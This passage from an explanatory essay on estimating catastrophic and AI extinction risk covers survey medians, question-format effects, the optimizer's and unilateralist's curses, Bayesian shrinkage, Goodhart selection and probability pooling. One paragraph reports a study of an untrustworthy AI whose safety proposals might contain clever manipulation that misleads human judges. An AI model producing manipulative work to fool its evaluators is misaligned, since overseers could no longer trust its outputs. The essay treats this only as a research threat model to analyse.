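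The panel also estimated the probability of a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert gave 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Superforecasters gave the highest estimate, and the three groups' mid-range probabilities differ by at most a factor of two.

Other medians depend heavily on who was surveyed. In February 2026, 59 people at a meeting for those who work on existential risk gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. A month later, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed the audience of a Harvard event built around the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. After the event, the median among 89 participants was 70%, for a question that assumed unimpeded AI development. People who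 choose to attend such an event are not a representative sample of the public, and the condition in the question would raise estimates.

### Percentages or odds

In the year of the tournament, the institute also surveyed 912 college graduates. Their median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both fall between the estimates of the superforecasters and the experts.

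The institute then went back to the same people with a list of ten events and their probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a newborn American becoming president (1 in 10 million). Respondents now answered by filling in the X in "1 in X".

| Median answer from the public | As a percentage | As 1 in X, with examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
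| Extinction from any cause by 2100 | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction by AI by 2100 | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

Changing the questionnaire moved the median by almost six orders of magnitude, far more than the gap between the experts' and superforecasters' medians.

It is hard to tell which answer is closer to what people believe. When the institute repeated the survey without the rarest examples, it found that several people were picking the lowest number offered. They may not grasp the difference between one in a thousand and one in a million, or they may be choosing the lowest number to say that the risk is very small. The percentage format has the opposite problem, because people who mean "unlikely" give a number like 2%. Karger's example is Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who described herself as an optimist about AI and gave a 15% chance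 of extinction.

The experiment changed both the form of the answer and the list of examples. Readers of the institute's announcement disagreed about which change had the larger effect, and about whether the experts' 3% would hold up under the same test. A member of the institute's staff expected a smaller effect on experts, because they already had opinions, and on superforecasters, because they are used to handling probabilities. A critic replied that even an effect a thousand times smaller would still change the risk estimates enormously. As of September 2024 the institute had not run the test on either group. It had begun a different experiment, in which people estimate small probabilities that can be checked against statistics, such as the chance of death by lightning. Early results suggested that some ways of asking produce more accurate answers.

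According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its surveys of AI researchers, answers to several questions changed with apparently unimportant choices of wording, so the organisation keeps asking each question in several ways.

### Figures from developers and leading researchers

Individuals who give a number in public cover almost the whole range. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists these estimates of the chance that AI leads to catastrophe:

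| Person | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, computer scientist | 99.9% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, AI safety researcher | above 95% |
| Dan Hendrycks, AI safety researcher | above 80% |
| Holden Karnofsky, writer on AI risk | 50% |
| Paul Christiano, pioneer of training AI from human feedback | 46% |
| Yoshua Bengio, neural network pioneer | 20% |
| Elon Musk, founder of the AI company xAI | 10–30% |
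| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | 10–25% |
| Geoffrey Hinton, neural network pioneer | 10–20% |
| Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of Ethereum | 10% |
| Yann LeCun, neural network pioneer | below 0.01% |

Such lists are rough because some of the people meant extinction and others a permanent loss of human control, over different periods. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) puts Hinton at 50%, at least two and a half times the figure above. Hinton has given both a higher figure, as a personal view, and a lower one, after allowing for the opinions of others. LeCun has declined to name a number and has said only that extinction by AI is less likely than extinction by asteroid, which would place the estimate well below one in a million for this century. People who think the danger is negligible seldom state a probability, so public lists leave out most of the lowest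 estimates.

The lowest estimate from the two heads of AI companies on the list is 10%. That is 26 times the tournament superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100, although the two figures are for different outcomes. Both company heads develop AI anyway, so a model of the curse in which the person with the lowest estimate decides does not describe them well. A difference in action thresholds probably explains more. Jones's calculations, for example, allow thresholds anywhere from about 2% to 95%.

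In 2025 Max Tegmark proposed that AI companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that people will lose control of a highly advanced AI. The name refers to Arthur Compton's disputed limit of three in a million on the probability that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. According to the novelist Pearl Buck's 1959 account, the physicists calculated a probability slightly below that limit and the project continued, but the wartime report gives no probability. Publishing a calculation would at least let outsiders examine its steps, which they can't do with a bare estimate such as "10–25%".

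### The shape of the answers

Most of these distributions include people who answer exactly zero. At least seven participants in the tournament did so for extinction by AI. The 5th percentile of the AI researchers' answers is 0%, so at least about one in twenty of them gave zero or something very close to it. Zero has no logarithm, so measuring the spread in orders of magnitude requires leaving these people out or replacing their zeros with an arbitrary small number. Either choice affects the low end of the distribution, which determines the outcome when the most optimistic actor can go ahead alone.

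Many people also choose round numbers such as 1%, 5% or 10%. A median can then stay at 5% while opinions shift, or jump to 10% when only a few people change their minds. This clustering makes medians look more reliable than they are. For extinction from any cause, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the superforecasters' median is only twice the lower end, according to a comment on the institute's announcement. That interval measures how precisely the survey located the middle forecaster, not how uncertain the forecasters were.

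Below the median the answers trail off over many orders of magnitude, while above it they run into the ceiling at 100%. On a logarithmic scale, 90% and 99.9% are only 0.05 orders of magnitude apart, although they imply chances of survival that differ by a factor of 100. Log-odds treat both ends alike:

log-odds = log₁₀(p / (1 − p))

An estimate of 50% has log-odds of 0, 90% has +0.95 and 99.9% has +3. For small probabilities, log-odds are almost the same as the ordinary logarithm, with 1% at −2.00 and 0.01% at −4.00. They also separate high estimates that the ordinary logarithm puts close together.

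The next table converts the ranges into rough spreads by assuming that the logarithms of the estimates are normally distributed, which is only loosely true. The full range of 88 draws from a normal distribution is typically about 4.8 standard deviations wide.

| Group | Number of answers | Where the answers lie | Rough spread, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 88 | lowest and highest differ by 11 orders, without zeros | 2.3 |
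| AI experts, 2022 | 29 | all but two between 0.1% and near certainty | 0.8, without the two |
| General existential-risk experts, 2022 | 15 | within one or two orders | 0.3 to 0.6 |
| Superforecasters and experts together, without zeros | about 160 | middle 90% from 1 in a million to 37% | 1.7 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | 1,321 | middle 90% from 0% to 70% | 0.7, from the upper half only |
| The eleven individuals listed above | 11 | below 0.01% to 99.9% | 1.1 |

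The first four rows concern extinction by AI before 2100. The superforecasters' 2.3 depends on a single very low answer, so the combined group's 1.7 is more reliable. Nearly all the spread among the eleven individuals comes from LeCun's estimate, and without it the spread drops to 0.4. In log-odds, their spread is 1.7, or 1.2 without LeCun, because log-odds also reflect the disagreement between Karnofsky and Yampolskiy. The AI researchers' spread rises from 0.7 to 1.0 in log-odds.

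### Disagreement and error

If two estimates of the same probability differ by a factor of k, at least one of them is wrong by a factor of √k or more. This minimum error is a factor of 16 for the 22 people in the adversarial collaboration and about 300,000 for the highest and lowest superforecasters.

Treating these differences as errors assumes that there is one true probability. For a one-off event such as extinction, that can only mean something like the figure a careful person would reach with all the available evidence. Some of the disagreement also arises because people mean different outcomes by "catastrophe" or consider different periods, so they can give very different numbers without either being mistaken. In the adversarial collaboration, for example, the two camps were much closer on the thousand-year question. Such differences in meaning are less likely to explain the 1.7 orders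 of magnitude in the tournament, because everyone there answered the same question.

A larger problem is that the spread can understate the error in the estimates, because it does not show errors that people share. Among the tournament's experts, 42% had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where many people discuss existential risk and read the same books, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Experts who take their estimates from Ord's book will agree with one another, but their agreement adds no evidence. The questionnaire can also cause shared error, since asking for percentages may push everyone's estimates upwards, and comparing the answers would not reveal this.

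Language models give unusually similar estimates. Kauk asked 241 models from 33 developers the question put to AI researchers in 2023. Their median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a range of less than one order of magnitude. Models released after early March 2026 agreed more closely than older ones. About 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements, since the models probably echo published estimates in their training data. Ten companies that each asked a different model how dangerous a project was would therefore get something close to a single opinion.

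A simple formula shows how quickly shared errors use up the value of numbers. If every pair of N estimates has a correlation ρ between its errors, the average of the N is as accurate as the average of

N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

independent estimates. However large N becomes, this never exceeds 1/ρ.

| Correlation | 5 estimates | 80 estimates | 241 estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 9.0 | 9.6 |
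| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Nobody can measure how correlated experts' errors on extinction risks are, because the true probabilities are unknown. If the correlation were a moderate 0.5, the tournament's 80 experts would provide about as much information as two independent judges.

Forecasters' uncertainty about their own answers also suggests that the spread between forecasters understates the error. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that this uncertainty and the disagreement between forecasters each account for roughly half of the total variation in the institute's panel. Because variances add, the total standard deviation is about √2 times that of the disagreement alone. If the same held for the logarithms of extinction estimates, the tournament's standard deviation of 1.7 would imply a total of about 2.4. This is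 only a guess, because most of the panel's questions concern the progress of AI, and it would be too low if forecasters were overconfident about their own answers.

The visible disagreement still matters for the unilateralist's curse. With a spread of 1.7, the lowest of five estimates is typically about 80 times below the middle of the group. Potential builders may also start out more optimistic than any panel of forecasters, because people who consider a technology very dangerous tend to study its risks or avoid it, while those who consider it safe are more willing to build it.

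## How much to believe an extreme estimate

The builder with the lowest estimate may put the risk a hundred or a million times lower than most forecasters do. Under Bayes' rule, how far the builder or a reader should believe that estimate depends on what they believed beforehand and on how often estimates of that kind are badly wrong.

### Shrinking an estimate towards the prior

Smith and Winkler also proposed a remedy for the optimizer's curse in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. The decision-maker writes down a prior distribution for the true values and another for the errors in the estimates, uses Bayes' rule to revise each estimate, and chooses by the revised estimates. If both distributions are right, the chosen option will, on average, be as good as expected.

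The calculation is short when both distributions are normal. Suppose that the logarithm of the true risk has a prior with centre m and standard deviation τ, and that log errors have a spread of σ. The centre of the revised belief, in base-10 logarithms, is

w × estimate + (1 − w) × m, where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

If the prior is centred on 1% with τ = 1, and the estimate is 1 in a trillion with σ = 1, the weight w is one half. The updated belief is then centred on 1 in 10 million, halfway between the two on the logarithmic scale. With σ = 0.42, the reactor study's spread, it would be 1 in 32 billion, and with σ = 2 it would be 1 in 10,000.

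A laboratory deciding whether to release a gene drive should base its decision on the average of its belief about the risk, which is higher than the centre. If it starts from the same prior and estimates the risk at 0.01% with σ = 1, its belief has a centre of 0.1% and an average of 0.38%. The average is above the action threshold of 0.1%, so the laboratory should not release the drive. It would need an estimate below about 1 in 140,000 to justify a release.

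When all estimates are equally reliable, shrinkage lowers the decision-maker's expectations without changing the choice. It can change the choice when some estimates are noisier than others. A commenter on the post about beating the curse gives the example of ten boxes of gold coins. One box is accurately labeled 50. The labels on the other nine are off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die, and the highest is 60. Each of those nine boxes actually holds 45 coins, so the box labeled 50 is the best choice.

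### Fat-tailed errors

The compromise at 1 in 10 million is odd because either the expectation of about 1% or the estimate of 1 in a trillion must be badly wrong, and neither supports a figure in between. Gagnon (2023), in *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression*, calls this compromise undesirable and attributes it to the thin tails of the normal distribution.

If the prior and the estimate's error are both normal with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, an error of ten orders is about 5 × 10²¹ times less likely than no error, and a true risk ten orders from the centre of the prior is just as improbable. Two deviations of five orders each are together only about 7 × 10¹⁰ times less likely than none, so an estimate ten orders from the centre is best explained by an error of five orders and a true risk five orders from the centre. If the errors instead follow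 a Student-t distribution (ν = 3, with the same interquartile range), an error of ten orders is only about 1,900 times less likely than none, and the best explanation is that the prior was about right and the estimate was wrong.

The table starts from the prior centred on 1% with τ = 1 and gives the centre of the belief (the average of the log probability) after a single estimate. It uses the error distributions compared in the section on extreme value theory, each of which has the same middle half as a normal distribution with σ = 1.

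| Estimate | Normal errors | Exponential errors | Student-t errors, ν = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.32% | 0.31% | 0.31% |
| 0.01% | 0.10% | 0.14% | 0.12% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.03% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 0.09% | 0.09% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.001% | 0.09% | 0.19% |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.00001% | 0.09% | 0.39% |

The shape of the tail makes no difference for an estimate of 0.1%, but it does for much lower estimates. If errors are normal, the belief keeps falling with the estimate, without limit. If errors are exponential, the belief stops falling about one order of magnitude below the prior. If errors follow a Student-t distribution, the belief falls until the estimate reaches about 1 in 100,000 and then rises back toward the prior, so an estimate of 1 in a trillion lowers the belief less than an estimate of 0.1% does.

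The turning point comes from how strongly an estimate pulls on the belief. If the two are x orders apart, the pull is the slope of the logarithm of the error distribution at x. For normal errors it is x/σ², which grows with distance. For Student-t errors with scale s it is

(ν + 1) × x / (ν × s² + x²)

This is close to a straight line while x is small, because the middle of a Student-t distribution looks like a normal one. It peaks where x equals s√ν, here about 1.5 orders, and then dies away as (ν + 1)/x. The prior pulls back with a strength of 1/τ² for each order the belief has moved. For an estimate D orders from the prior's centre, with D large, the two balance when the belief has moved by about

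τ² × (ν + 1) / D

orders of magnitude. With ν = 3, τ = 1 and D = 10 this is 0.4 orders, which takes 1% to 0.4%.

Gagnon (2025), in *Simple proof of robustness for Bayesian heavy-tailed linear regression models*, credits Bruno de Finetti with proposing, in 1961, that such conflicts be handled with heavy-tailed distributions. Dennis Lindley gave a first analysis in 1968, and Philip Dawid, Bruce Hill and Anthony O'Hagan developed a formal theory in the 1970s. Statisticians call the subject "resolution of conflict". Gagnon demonstrates the effect by fitting a line to 20 points and moving the last point steadily upwards. A model with normal errors keeps tilting the line towards that point as the point moves, but a model with Student-t errors does not.

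When the prior and the estimate conflict, the resulting belief is closer to the one with the lighter tail. If the prior has the Student-t tail and the errors are normal, an estimate of 1 in a trillion leads to a belief of about 1 in 400 billion. If both have the Student-t tail, the belief splits into two humps, one near 1% and one near 1 in a trillion, with little in between. The analyst then cannot tell which source is wrong, and the average probability falls only by about half, since about half the belief remains near 1%. *Modelling conflicting information using subexponential distributions and related classes* (Andrade and Omey, 2012) therefore recommends choosing the tails so that conflicts resolve in favour of the more credible source.

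For estimates of catastrophe, the record of confident estimates is a reason to put the heavy tail on the errors. Under the Student-t errors in the table, counting any risk above 100% as 100%, the average probability starts at about 8% and never falls below about 1%, however low the estimate is. A laboratory with this prior and a 0.1% threshold could therefore never justify a release with a single low estimate.

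Ord and colleagues treat the chance that an argument is flawed as fixed, say 1 in 1,000, however small the probability it reports. But by the same reasoning as above, a very surprising estimate is itself evidence of a flaw. Suppose that 999 estimates in 1,000 have normal errors with a spread of 1 order of magnitude, and that the remaining one contains a mistake that raises its spread to 5. For someone with the prior centred on 1%, an estimate of 1 in a trillion is about three million times more likely to contain the mistake than not.

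Distrusting extreme estimates can lead to error, because some risks really are tiny. Gagnon notes that robust methods are harder to compute than methods that assume normal errors, and less efficient when the data contain no outliers. An astronomer who calculates that a well-observed asteroid has a 1 in a trillion chance of hitting the Earth next year is using a method with a long record of success, so the errors are unlikely to have a tail as fat as ν = 3. The choice of tail should therefore depend on how the analyst reached the number, but the theory gives little help with that choice. O'Hagan and Pericchi (2012), in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, say that the theory's results come nowhere near covering models as complex as those in practical use.

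### Where the prior comes from

*Info-Gap Theory and the Optimizer’s Curse* (2025), a lecture on decisions under severe uncertainty, accepts that Smith and Winkler's method removes the curse but raises the problem of where to get the distributions. Commenters on the post about beating the curse raise the same problem, and one suspects that the method may only mask old mistakes, since the prior is another estimate. The lecture proposes looking for an option that is good enough instead of the best one.

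When analysts have many similar cases, they can estimate the prior from the cases themselves. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) does this for batches of experiments, giving the true effects a normal prior whose variance has one part common to all experiments and one part specific to each. The specific part follows an inverse-gamma distribution, which amounts to giving each effect a Student-t prior. An experiment with a truly exceptional effect can therefore avoid most of the shrinkage applied to the others. The statistics blog post *The optimizer's curse* describes a 2007 paper on decision trees by Erwann Rogard, Hao Lu and the post's author. They considered both hierarchical Bayesian inference, in which the estimate for each case draws on the others, and the parametric bootstrap, which repeats the analysis on simulated data to estimate how much it exaggerates.

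No comparable batch of catastrophes exists, so people have to choose a prior by judgement, and fat-tailed errors make that choice matter more. Suppose one reader starts at 1% and another at 1 in a million, and both read an estimate of 1 in a trillion. With normal errors they end up at 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, a factor of 100 apart. With Student-t errors they end up at 0.39% and about 1 in 5 million, a factor of 20,000 apart, which is more than the factor of 10,000 between their starting points.

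A heavy-tailed prior protects against putting its centre in the wrong place, but not against making it far too narrow. Gagnon shows that even a Student-t prior becomes a single point that no data can shift as its scale shrinks to zero, and suggests using a prior with flat tails when the scale may be far too small.

### Selecting hard on a noisy measure

The discussion so far has taken a single estimate as given, but people often find an estimate by screening many projects and keeping the ones that look safest. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, Thomas and Kwa (2023) worked out when this kind of search still finds anything good.

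V is the true value of an option and X is the error in measuring it, so the measurement is V + X. V and X are independent. Searching harder means raising the bar t and looking only at options whose measurement exceeds it. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, a technical sequel, proves two results about the average true value of the options that pass.

The first applies when X is subexponential, meaning roughly that the sum of two independent draws exceeds a very high bar only because one of them does so almost alone. Power-law and lognormal tails have this property. If, in addition,

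t^p × Pr(V > t) / Pr(X > t) → 0 for some p above 1

so that the tail of the true values is lighter than the tail of the errors by more than a linear factor, then

E[V | V + X > t] → E[V]

When errors are heavy-tailed, the options that pass an extremely high bar can be no better on average than options picked at random. The result is different when the error X has a tail lighter than any exponential, meaning that Pr(X > t + 1) / Pr(X > t) → 0 as t → ∞. In that case, if the true value V has a finite mean and no upper limit, the average true value of the options that pass grows without bound as the bar rises.

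Suppose an estimate is the sum of a true value V and an error X. If both are normally distributed, a very high estimate most likely combines a fairly large true value with a fairly large error, because the probability of larger values falls off so quickly. Fewer than 1% of the values above four standard deviations are also above five. In a heavy tail, the chance that a value goes one step higher increases with each step, and a very high estimate nearly always comes from one component alone. If V and X have equally heavy tails, the estimate is almost all true value or almost all error, with even odds. If X has the heavier tail, the estimate is almost all error.

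The proof divides the possible true values into four regions. Very low values contribute almost nothing, and neither do very high values, which are too rare compared with errors of the same size. The wide region between ordinary and very high values also contributes little, because clearing the bar there requires V and X both to be moderately large, which is less likely than one of them being very large. Across the remaining region of ordinary values, the tail of X is so flat that they all clear the bar at nearly the same rate, so their average does not change.

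Let V be the number of orders of magnitude by which a project's true risk lies below the typical one, and X the number by which its estimate falls below its true risk. If true risks are lognormal and X has a Student-t distribution, the projects with the lowest estimates are, in the limit, no safer than average. If X is normal, a lower estimate always means a safer project. Exponential errors meet neither condition, and in the table above the gain from selecting low estimates levels off for them. The theorem describes only the limit. Under milder selection, Thomas and Kwa's examples follow the same pattern as the Student-t column, where some search helps and more search undoes the gain.

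Thomas and Kwa considered using an untrustworthy AI to produce safety research by generating many proposals and keeping the one human judges rate highest. If the judges' errors have a heavier tail than the proposals' quality, the top-rated proposal could be worthless.

### Errors that depend on the truth

These results depend heavily on independence. Thomas and Kwa concede that it fails in practice, for instance because complicated plans have larger effects and are harder to evaluate. A reviewer of their post objects more strongly, arguing that a proxy usually fails because it stops tracking the goal in unfamiliar conditions, and that a proposal containing very clever manipulation would mislead a judge in a way that does not resemble random noise.

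If the error is independent of the true value, selection can be useless but not harmful, because the options that pass are never worse on average than the whole pool. Thomas and Kwa show that this guarantee disappears when the error depends on the true value. In their example, the errors average zero for every true value, but hard selection still gives a worse result than random choice.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart’s law*, studied dependent errors in two cases. In the first, the goal and the error are jointly normal, with variances a and b and a covariance of c. When the measurement exceeds a high bar m, the average value of the goal is close to

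m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that a is larger than b. The fraction is then positive, and the goal keeps improving as it does with independent errors, but at a different rate.

That assumption may fail for estimates of catastrophe, which can differ more than the true risks do. Suppose that true risks have a standard deviation of 1 order of magnitude and errors 2, with a correlation of −0.75, so that people tend to understate risk most for the most dangerous projects. The fraction of an estimate's distance from typical that we should expect in the true risk is then (1 − 1.5) / (1 + 4 − 3) = −0.25. A project whose estimate is four orders of magnitude below the typical one would be, on average, ten times more dangerous than typical. With independent errors, it would be about six times safer. Such a negative correlation arises when most of a project's danger comes from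 a route that analysts tend to miss, because the route raises the true risk without raising the estimate.

In Majka and El-Mhamdi's second case, the goal has an exponential distribution, the error has a power-law tail, and large errors come with small values of the goal. As the bar m rises, the average value of the goal falls toward its minimum in proportion to 1/m^(b−1), where a larger b now means a lighter error tail. With b = 3, raising the bar tenfold cuts that average a hundredfold. A lighter tail does more damage here because a large error then comes with an even smaller goal. This single constructed case shows that heavy-tailed selection can do active harm, but not how often it does.

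### Ranking a hundred threats

The same mathematics can make a risk look too large. The blogger titotal argued this in June 2026 in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, about people who list possible causes of human extinction, estimate the probability of each, and worry most about the one with the highest estimate.

The post simulates a researcher who estimates the probability that each of 100 threats will cause extinction. The true probabilities follow a power law that starts at 1 in 10 million, with threats becoming about ten times rarer for each tenfold rise in probability. Each estimate is the true probability multiplied by a lognormal error with σ = 2, which titotal chose after looking at how widely forecasters disagree. Estimates are capped at 100%. In one run, the threat with the highest estimate had an estimated 6.64% chance of killing everyone and a true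 chance of 0.00002%. Over several thousand runs, the median overestimate of the top threat was a factor of about 60,000.

The size of this figure follows from Smith and Winkler's method with a different prior. On a logarithmic scale, a power law whose density falls as p^(−α) becomes an exponential distribution. Bayes' rule with normal errors then tells the researcher to lower an estimate by

2.3 × (α − 1) × σ²

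orders of magnitude, unless that would take it below the floor. With titotal's α = 2 and σ = 2 this is 9.2 orders, more than the seven orders between the floor and certainty. Nearly every estimate in the simulation should therefore end up close to the floor, and the ranking contains hardly any information.

The post tests how far the result depends on its settings:

| Change to the model | Median overestimate of the top threat |
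|---|---|
| None | about 60,000 times |
| 10 threats | about 1,000 times |
| 1,000 threats | about a million times |
| Researcher understates every threat 1,000-fold on average | about 10 times |
| Researcher overstates every threat 1,000-fold on average | about 100 billion times |
| α = 1.5 and σ = 1.5 | more than 100 times |

With a floor of 1 in 10 million and a ceiling of 100%, an overestimate can't exceed a factor of ten million, so the largest figure requires a lower floor. Each extra unit of σ multiplies the overestimate by roughly 100. The effect can vanish or reverse only when there are few threats, small errors, a flatter power law and a strong bias towards optimism, all together.

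In another test, 50 of the threats are "grounded", with σ = 1, and 50 are "speculative", with σ = 2. The true risks in both groups come from the same distribution. The top speculative threat typically appears 175 times more dangerous than the top grounded one, but is actually only a quarter as dangerous. titotal compares this with Ord's estimate, in his book, that the existential risk from AI is 100 times that from nuclear war. titotal argues that if Ord also considers the AI estimate much less certain, a correction could put nuclear war first.

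The post lists several weaknesses. Nobody can check the model, because nobody knows the true probabilities. Power laws describe the sizes of events within one kind of hazard, such as earthquakes, wars or terrorist attacks, but the probabilities of different hazards may not follow the same pattern. Errors that the threats share would probably weaken the effect. The post concludes that people should not neglect these threats, which can do great harm without killing everyone.

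Commenters on the post mostly criticize the simulation's settings. One objects that the true risks cover only about two orders of magnitude while the estimates cover eight, and that this choice produces the result. titotal answers with an example run at α = 1.5 and σ = 1.5, in which the true risks spanned seven orders of magnitude and the top threat still came out about 10,000 times too high. Another commenter objects that the model assumes truly probable threats are almost impossible and leaves no room for evidence to accumulate. The same commenter adds that several people identified the danger from AI independently, before anyone ranked it, whereas the post traces the concern to a small, closely connected community whose early overestimate could have spread. Both accounts are plausible, and neither side measures how independent the estimates are.

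A third commenter asks the most important question about the model, which is whether anyone has a prior that covers such different threats at all. With σ = 2 and titotal's power law as the prior, an estimate of 10% for extinction by AI shrinks to about 1 in 1.4 million. With the same σ and a normal prior centred on 1% with a standard deviation of 1, it shrinks to 1.6%. Changing only the prior therefore changes the answer by a factor of more than 20,000. Someone who thinks of AI as one item drawn at random from a long list of imaginable disasters will prefer the first prior, while someone who puts building machines more capable than people in a much smaller and more dangerous class will prefer something like the second.

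The calculation also shows that, once the prior and the size of the errors are fixed and the errors are independent, the correct adjustment depends only on the estimate itself. Someone who assessed one threat should therefore shrink the same figure exactly as much as someone who assessed a hundred. This answers two objections that the post discusses. Some people think it strange to cut an estimate by several orders of magnitude without learning anything new about the threat, and others say that the curse does not affect them because they estimated only AI and never ranked anything. According to titotal, coming first in a noisy ranking is itself new evidence that a threat is overrated, but under these conditions the ranking does not change the adjustment.

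Another reply is that someone choosing a cause to work on should still pick the one with the highest estimate if all the estimates are equally uncertain. Shrinkage would reorder threats only if their estimates differ in reliability.

### Lowest of one risk, highest of many

In the unilateralist's curse, the lowest of several estimates of one risk prevails, and that estimate is probably too low. The optimizer's curse, as titotal applies it, is that picking the highest estimate among many different risks probably means picking one that is too high.

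Both problems can affect AI, at different moments. A government or foundation faces titotal's problem if it compares AI with pandemics and nuclear war and spends most on whichever has the highest estimate. So does a journalist who asks experts about AI and not about supervolcanoes because AI already has a reputation for danger. The unilateralist's problem arises when several companies could each train or release a dangerous system without the others' consent.

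The two effects do not necessarily cancel, because they act on different parts of the error. Ranking threats tends to pick out errors that a whole field shares about one threat, while choosing among actors tends to pick out one actor's departure from the field. Suppose that five companies could build a dangerous AI and that their estimates of its risk have the forecasting tournament's spread of 1.7 orders of magnitude. The lowest estimate would typically be about 80 times below the middle one. If the middle estimate is right, the most optimistic company underestimates the risk by a factor of about 80. If the middle estimate is 60,000 times too high, as in titotal's default simulation, even the most optimistic company overestimates the risk by a factor of about 750. The companies would disagree by the same amount in both cases.

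Both selections favor underestimates when each actor also picks the project that looks safest from several. If five companies each assess five designs, all with the same true risk, and every error is independent with σ = 1, the lowest of the 25 estimates is typically about 80 times too low, compared with 13 times if each company has one design. A company would probably make similar mistakes about all its own designs, which would bring the first figure closer to the second.

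## Combining and correcting estimates

Five laboratories that can see one another's estimates could agree to act on a combined estimate instead of the lowest one. They would need a rule for combining the estimates, and common rules give very different answers when the estimates are far apart.

Suppose four laboratories estimate the risk of releasing a gene drive at 1% and a fifth estimates it at 1 in a trillion. The table compares this case with one from a comment on the LessWrong post *Average probabilities, not log odds*. In the comment, nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and a tenth puts it at 1 in 10.

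| Rule | Gene drive: one very low estimate | Lottery: one very high estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest estimate | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100 million |
| Harmonic mean | 5 in a trillion | 1 in 90 million |
| Geometric mean | 0.01% | 1 in 20 million |
| Median | 1% | 1 in 100 million |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.8% | 1% |

The geometric mean is the Nth root of the product of N numbers, or equivalently the exponential of the average of their logarithms. The harmonic mean is the reciprocal of the average of their reciprocals. A single low estimate can reduce the arithmetic mean of five numbers by at most a fifth, but it can pull the geometric mean arbitrarily close to zero. A single high estimate distorts the arithmetic mean most, so one overestimate of the odds can make a lottery ticket look worth buying. The median resists both errors as long as fewer than half the estimates are bad.

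The choice of rule also affects who controls the decision. With an action threshold of 0.1%, the fifth laboratory can bring the geometric mean below the threshold with any estimate under 1 in 10 million. Under the arithmetic mean, any laboratory can stop the release by estimating the risk above 0.5%. The median works as a majority vote, since three of the five estimates have to be below the threshold for the release to go ahead.

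No one can tell from the estimates alone whether an outlier is a mistake. In reply to the lottery comment, another reader imagines ten people estimating the chance of catching a virus that contains a particular genetic sequence. Nine see only that the sequence is long and answer 1 in 100 million. The tenth looks it up, finds it in every known variant of the COVID-19 virus, and answers 1 in 10. The estimates are the same as in the lottery example, but here the median is badly wrong.

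### Which average to use

Forecasters who favour the geometric mean usually apply it to the odds, p / (1 − p), and convert the result back to a probability. For small risks, using odds instead of probabilities makes almost no difference. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) illustrates the appeal of the geometric mean with a monster hiding under one of three beds. One expert has looked under the first bed and another under the second, and neither saw it. If each gives 0.1% to the bed they checked and splits the rest equally, the arithmetic mean gives the third bed 50%, while the geometric mean gives it 92%. The geometric mean preserves the evidence behind each expert's very low probability, which the arithmetic mean mostly discards.

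Defenders also point out that if all the forecasters agree on how strongly a piece of evidence bears on the question, the geometric mean of odds gives the same answer whether they update before or after pooling. Critics answer that the forecasters' weights should also change, because some of them predicted the evidence better than others.

*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for averaging probabilities instead. Suppose that exactly one of three events will happen, and that three experts each give 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the others. Averaging their log-odds gives each event about 32.5%, so the three probabilities add up to about 97% instead of 100%. The post also argues that one unreliable source can move an average of log-odds by any amount, and that expected losses depend on probabilities, not on their logarithms. A single estimate of zero also makes the geometric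 mean zero, which would happen with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament's estimates of extinction by AI.

Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, treat the choice of pooling rule as depending on where the reports come from. If each report is right in a different case and nobody knows which case applies, the arithmetic mean is correct. The geometric mean is correct if the reports repeat the same evidence, or if each report doubles the log-odds that its evidence justifies. If the reports rest on independent evidence and the prior odds were even, the correct method is to multiply the odds.

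For reports of 30% and 80%, these three rules give 55%, 57% and 63%. For reports of 1% and 1 in a trillion, they give 0.5%, 1 in 10 million and 1 in 100 trillion. Tammet and colleagues prove that the three results always fall on the same side of 50%, so the rules score the same on a test that counts only correct yes-or-no answers.

In the gene-drive example, the fifth laboratory has probably either missed a route to disaster or found a good reason to dismiss one. If the group thinks each of the five analyses is equally likely to be right, there is an 80% chance that the risk is 1%, so the arithmetic mean is correct. The geometric mean would be appropriate if the laboratories' errors were moderate and independent, but a disagreement of ten orders of magnitude is strong evidence against that.

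### Tests of the rules

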